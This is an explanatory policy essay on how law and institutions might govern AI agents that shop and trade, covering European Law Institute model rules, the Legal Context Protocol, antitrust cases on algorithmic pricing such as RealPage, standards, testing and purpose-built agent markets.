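The European Law Institute, an independent non-profit that drafts proposals for law reform, has written rules for consumers who use agents, which it calls digital assistants. Its members adopted the rules on 15 April 2025, according to the institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). Observers from the European Commission, consumer groups and retailers' associations followed the project, but the rules have no legal force unless a legislature enacts them.

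The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes four of the Model Rules' main provisions. Article 6 requires suppliers of digital assistants to let consumers confirm or object to what the assistant does, or opt out entirely. Article 12 deals with conflicts of interest, and Article 15 requires a supplier that learns of a problematic trader to warn its users. Article 22 lets a consumer escape the effects of an assistant's action if it departs from what one could reasonably expect. UNCITRAL's Model Law is less protective because an unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution.

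Critics at the webinar thought the institute had gone too far in places. The law professor Sophia Tang worried about fairness to traders who deal with unpredictable assistants, and that liability rules might discourage suppliers from innovating. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, welcomed the legal certainty but warned against rigid obligations. The counterargument is that suppliers design the assistants and are often better placed than shoppers to prevent mistakes.

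Article 22 would probably protect users better against a faulty assistant than against a bad convention. A user whose assistant accepts a price ten times the usual one can argue that nobody would have expected it. But when every assistant accepts the same poor terms, a trader can answer that this was to be expected. A consumer who wants to avoid a common practice would have to rely on the power to object or opt out.

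None of those four provisions settles whether a consumer may use an agent on a shop's site if the shop objects. *Algorithmic Contracts ADM Readiness Consumer Law* (2023), a presentation from an earlier stage of the project, asked what changes, if any, EU consumer law would need so that consumers could use digital assistants. One possible change would be to bar traders from blocking them. Amazon would then need a reason beyond its own preference to block Muse. Shops could fairly ask for exceptions to stop fraud or keep automated traffic from overloading their sites.

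The European Law Institute (ELI) is working with UNCITRAL on contract terms for automated dealings between businesses, which firms can adopt without waiting for legislation. The institute has not yet approved the 28 May draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026). Two firms could put the terms into an agreement that governs all their later automated deals, and the draft compares such an agreement to a private rulebook. A marketplace could also include the terms in its conditions for users.

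The hardest question is what to do when an agent produces an unexpected outcome. Under the draft, the parties can define "unexpected" by the limits in their contract, by what they could reasonably expect or by the settings the user chose. For example, if the contract limits orders to 500 panels, a buyer's agent that orders 5,000 has produced an unexpected outcome. The draft then offers four ways to deal with such outcomes.

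| Option | Result for the order of 5,000 panels |
|---|---|
| A | The buyer does not have to honour it |
| B | The buyer must object promptly, and the two firms may then agree to release the buyer |
| C | The buyer can reject it or keep it, and must promptly say which |
| D | The buyer can reject it by giving prompt notice, but otherwise has to honour it |

Option B gives the buyer the least protection, because the supplier can refuse to agree. Option A leaves the supplier most exposed, since it might ship the goods before learning of a problem.

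Firms that used such an agreement could also specify how long a quote lasts and renegotiate the deadline later. This works well between companies of similar size, but a small supplier on a large marketplace would probably have to accept the marketplace's chosen options. The terms also bind only those who agree to them, so they would not help a human buyer who had not signed. The European Law Institute plans terms for consumer contracts too. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* gives March 2027 as the scheduled end of that project.

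### Private legal infrastructure

McCormack and Hoffman argued in an April 2026 paper, *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure—and the Courts Are Coming*, that the companies building agent commerce, and the institutions that support it, should shape its legal foundations now rather than wait for lawsuits. According to the American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, they doubt that ordinary market development will supply the missing legal infrastructure. Without it, courts and regulators would apply doctrines not designed for autonomous agents, with expensive and inconsistent results.

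McCormack has worked on one such foundation, the Legal Context Protocol. The arbitration association launched it on 24 June with Integra Ledger, a blockchain company, and founding contributors that include Google, IBM and the retailer Wayfair. Its purpose is to prove which terms governed a deal. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains how it works:

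1. The seller makes its terms available where an agent can find them.
2. Before committing, the buyer's agent retrieves the terms and checks them against a fingerprint, a code calculated from the text. Changing the text would change the code.
3. If the agent goes ahead, the payment record includes the fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms.
4. In a dispute, anyone with a copy can recalculate the code and see whether it matches.

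This would help people know and contest what their agents had agreed to. If a supplier claimed that its terms had always included a 30-second limit, the firm could check. The protocol doesn't determine whether a term is fair or enforceable, though, and McCormack says it does not fix mistakes by the AI model or resolve doubts about an agent's authority. It also applies only to written terms, because an unwritten habit leaves no document to fingerprint. Sellers might still have more trouble relying on such a habit if they had a standard place to state it and didn't.

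The need for new infrastructure is debatable, since even the launch announcement acknowledges that contract law has long accommodated automated deals. The stronger argument for it is that the records are missing. Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem* counts more than 20 protocols for agent commerce as of March 2026 and finds that none deals with what happens when a transaction goes wrong. The protocol's own promoters made this comparison, but it is consistent with developers' focus on payment, identity and checkout.

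The association also has an interest in the outcome, because it charges fees for administering disputes and could receive many more cases if agent commerce grows. McCormack nonetheless calls it a credible neutral, on the grounds that it is a non-profit with no commercial stake in the number of transactions. Legal Context Protocol's *Reference Implementation* shows that Integra's version connects its dispute service to the association. Sellers don't have to include an arbitration clause, and other developers can connect to other providers. Still, many firms may copy the first working version, which would make the association their default forum.

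The founders intend to hand the protocol to an independent foundation, which would reduce this conflict of interest. A reference version that offered several dispute services on equal terms would reduce it further. Arbitration is also usually private, so if arbitrators handled most disputes over agents' conventions, other buyers might never learn which conventions the arbitrators had rejected.

### Competition law

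Better records and fairer procedures would do little about sellers whose agents independently keep prices high. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, applies only if there is an agreement, and a seller does not make an agreement just by watching its rivals and matching their prices. In the pricing experiments, agents reached high prices without exchanging messages, so a customer could show that it was overcharged and still lose the case.

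Donald Turner, a law professor who later ran the US government's antitrust division, gave a reason for this limit in 1962. He argued that a court can't sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals when it sets its prices. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers who keep prices high, expecting others to do the same, have in effect accepted one another's offers. He argued that courts could punish them, but courts have mostly sided with Turner.

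Turner's objection is weaker when software sets prices. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law prohibit certain kinds of pricing program, because investigators can test a program in ways they can't test a manager. They could give it a rival's price cut and see whether it retaliates. A court could then order a specific change, such as limiting how quickly the program may respond. Language models make such testing harder, since small changes in wording can alter the prices they set and a developer may update the model before the trial.

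The best-known American litigation concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Renters and governments alleged that landlords used it to fix prices. The landlords shared a provider that collected data from competing properties, unlike four suppliers whose agents separately learn to charge $205. This gave the plaintiffs evidence to argue that the landlords had an agreement.

The fund for the renters' settlements totals $359,925,000, according to Angeion Group's official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settling defendants also agreed to change their business practices but denied wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right. Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court had approved the deal, though a legal expert cautioned that it was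 not necessarily the final word on algorithmic pricing.

Public authorities also brought cases. In November 2025 RealPage agreed with the US Justice Department to stop using competitors' private data when recommending current rents, and to train its models only on private data at least a year old. Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* and *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case* report further settlements in 2026. These deals have changed how one industry handles data, but they don't set legal precedent. In a separate 2025 case, the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software, because their separate licences did not restrain competition between them.

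Some states have responded with new laws. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", defined as a method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence prices or other commercial terms. It prohibits using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing someone into adopting the algorithm's recommendations. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only housing. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that coordinates prices among owners.

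AB 325 could apply to four suppliers that used the same agent to read one another's prices, but someone would have to prove an agreement or coercion. If each supplier had chosen its agent separately and was free to ignore it, the law probably wouldn't apply. Extending it to cover them might protect customers, but it could also punish a supplier that didn't know the software would keep prices high.

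European law also starts from agreements and "concerted practices", meaning coordination without a full agreement. In 1993 the European Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation. In *Eturas* (2016), travel agencies were sent a message through a shared online booking system saying that their discounts would be capped. The court held that agencies aware of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting publicly. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a company is responsible for its pricing software much as it is for an employee.

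Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has a power that suits agents' conventions better, because it can investigate a whole market and order changes without finding that anyone broke the law. Germany gave its competition authority a similar power in 2023. An authority could, for example, require sellers to change prices less often, or stop a platform from giving them instant data on their rivals. But such investigations are slow and expensive, and they let officials impose costs on firms that did nothing illegal. It would make sense to reserve them for large, lasting harm that other laws can't address.

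### Standards, testing and supervision

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which Mondaq's *Agentic AI commerce* says is meant to support secure agents that can work with one another. *The Problem* dates it to February 2026 and notes that it covers identity and authorisation but not contract terms or disputes. Identity standards could still help, because a record of bad conduct is useful only if it stays attached to the person or company responsible. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, so sellers and agent developers would need some other reason to adopt them.

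Who writes the standards also matters. Anyone can join an IETF mailing list without paying, but an engineer at Google can follow the discussion during working hours and a builder can't. The European Union partly addresses this by funding organisations that represent consumers and small businesses in official standards work. The bodies that govern agent protocols could fund similar organisations, including some that represent people who buy without agents. But wider participation can slow the work down, as it did with Do Not Track.

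Developers could also test agents in groups before releasing them, since testing a single agent reveals little about the conventions a group will form. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes simulated economies in which policymakers and firms could try out rules and market designs. A useful test for the quote market would include agents from several developers and people buying without agents.

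Such tests need many runs. If a design leads to a harmful convention in a share *h* of markets, the chance of seeing at least one case in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

When *h* is 1%, 20 runs have only an 18% chance of revealing the problem. A 95% chance takes about 300 runs. Even then, the real market may contain a model that nobody tested.

Regulators could use logs from real markets to find what the tests missed. With timestamps for quotes and acceptances, they could find the 30-second limit without waiting for a lawsuit. But publishing detailed price data could help sustain the high prices it was meant to expose, because sellers could see and respond to one another's price cuts sooner. Limiting the detailed data to regulators and approved researchers, and publishing only delayed summaries, would reduce that risk and protect buyers' privacy.

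A regulator could require a trading halt for sudden failures. American stock exchanges pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. A similar rule could stop agents from tripling the price of steel within a minute by copying one another. But halts can cause panic if traders rush to sell before one begins. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it within a week. A halt also wouldn't catch a price that rose to $205 over several months, or a deadline that never moved.

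Expiry dates would suit those slower problems better. A protocol or an agent's default setting could lapse after a year unless its owner reviewed and renewed it. The date would also give firms in a locked-in market an occasion to switch together, which they otherwise lack. In the earlier example, suppliers earned $5 more per quote with a five-minute deadline but had to spend $2.50 per quote to rebuild their systems, for a net gain of $2.50. A review that costs 20 cents per quote is therefore worthwhile if it has more than an 8% chance of producing the switch. However, frequent reviews would make it harder for firms to plan, and expiry dates would not work on habits that nobody owns, because there is no default setting to lapse.

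### Markets designed for agents

A more ambitious plan is to build separate markets for agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify agent economies by whether people designed them and by their permeability, meaning how easily events inside them affect the human economy. They expect a large, highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless people intervene. As a warning, they cite the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices.

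Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, suggest several ways to limit the spread of such a crisis. Agents could trade in their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. They could carry signed credentials recording, for example, how many deals they had completed. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that broke the rules, and might make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. Because people can't follow trading at this speed, other agents would help supervise it.

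One proposal, adapted from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, aims to prevent people with better agents from getting everything they want. It gives each user the same amount of virtual currency to bid for shared resources. Suppose two travellers each start with 100 credits. One spends 70 on a room by the beach, and the other spends 30 on a room near the station. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if neither would rather have the other's room and remaining credits.

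Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets don't guarantee equal results, because a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly. They also say that people without agents would need some additional arrangement. A completely sealed market would be useless, since the agents eventually have to buy things that people want.

A partial barrier could help the human buyer if suppliers sold to people through a separate channel, where the agents' 30-second limit didn't apply. Suppliers might close that channel once few people used it, so a regulator would have to require them to keep it open. A designed market also concentrates power in its designer. If the rules were wrong, the same mistake would affect everyone inside, which is the danger Zdybel identifies. It would be safer to begin with a small market that firms could leave.

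### How the responses compare

| Response | Can people know? | Can they contest? | Can they leave? | Can they change it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave conventions alone | Often not | Rarely | Less easily as use spreads | If enough users move together | Harm to outsiders |
| Courts require notice | Yes, before a usage binds them | If the loss justifies a lawsuit | Often, by contract | Slowly | Litigation |
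| European Law Institute's consumer rules | Mostly | Yes | By objecting or opting out | Through a legislature | Slower purchases and duties for suppliers |
| Model business terms | If they sign | Yes | Depends on bargaining power | By renegotiating | No protection for outsiders |
| Legal Context Protocol | Written terms only | With better evidence | Little effect | Through its contributors | Private influence over disputes |
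| Competition law | Sometimes | Yes, but proof is difficult | More easily if rivals compete | Through remedies | Long investigations |
| Open standards bodies | Yes | Yes, if they can take part | Depends on adoption | Yes | Delay |
| Designed agent markets | Yes | Depends on the operator | Only if another market exists | Through the operator | One mistake affects everyone |

Requiring notice of the 30-second limit offers the most protection for the least burden. The supplier only has to add a line to its quote, and the buyer can then answer in time, ask for longer or go elsewhere. A court could adopt the requirement without predicting how agent commerce will develop. If every supplier then printed the same deadline and refused to extend it, notice would no longer be enough, and a legislature would have to decide whether people need a minimum time to reply.

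Notice does almost nothing about prices, which customers can already see. A competition authority would have to change the conditions that sustain the price, perhaps by limiting how much the sellers' agents can see or how quickly they can react. It would need to test the remedy on groups of agents first, because a change that lowers prices with one combination of models may not do so with another.
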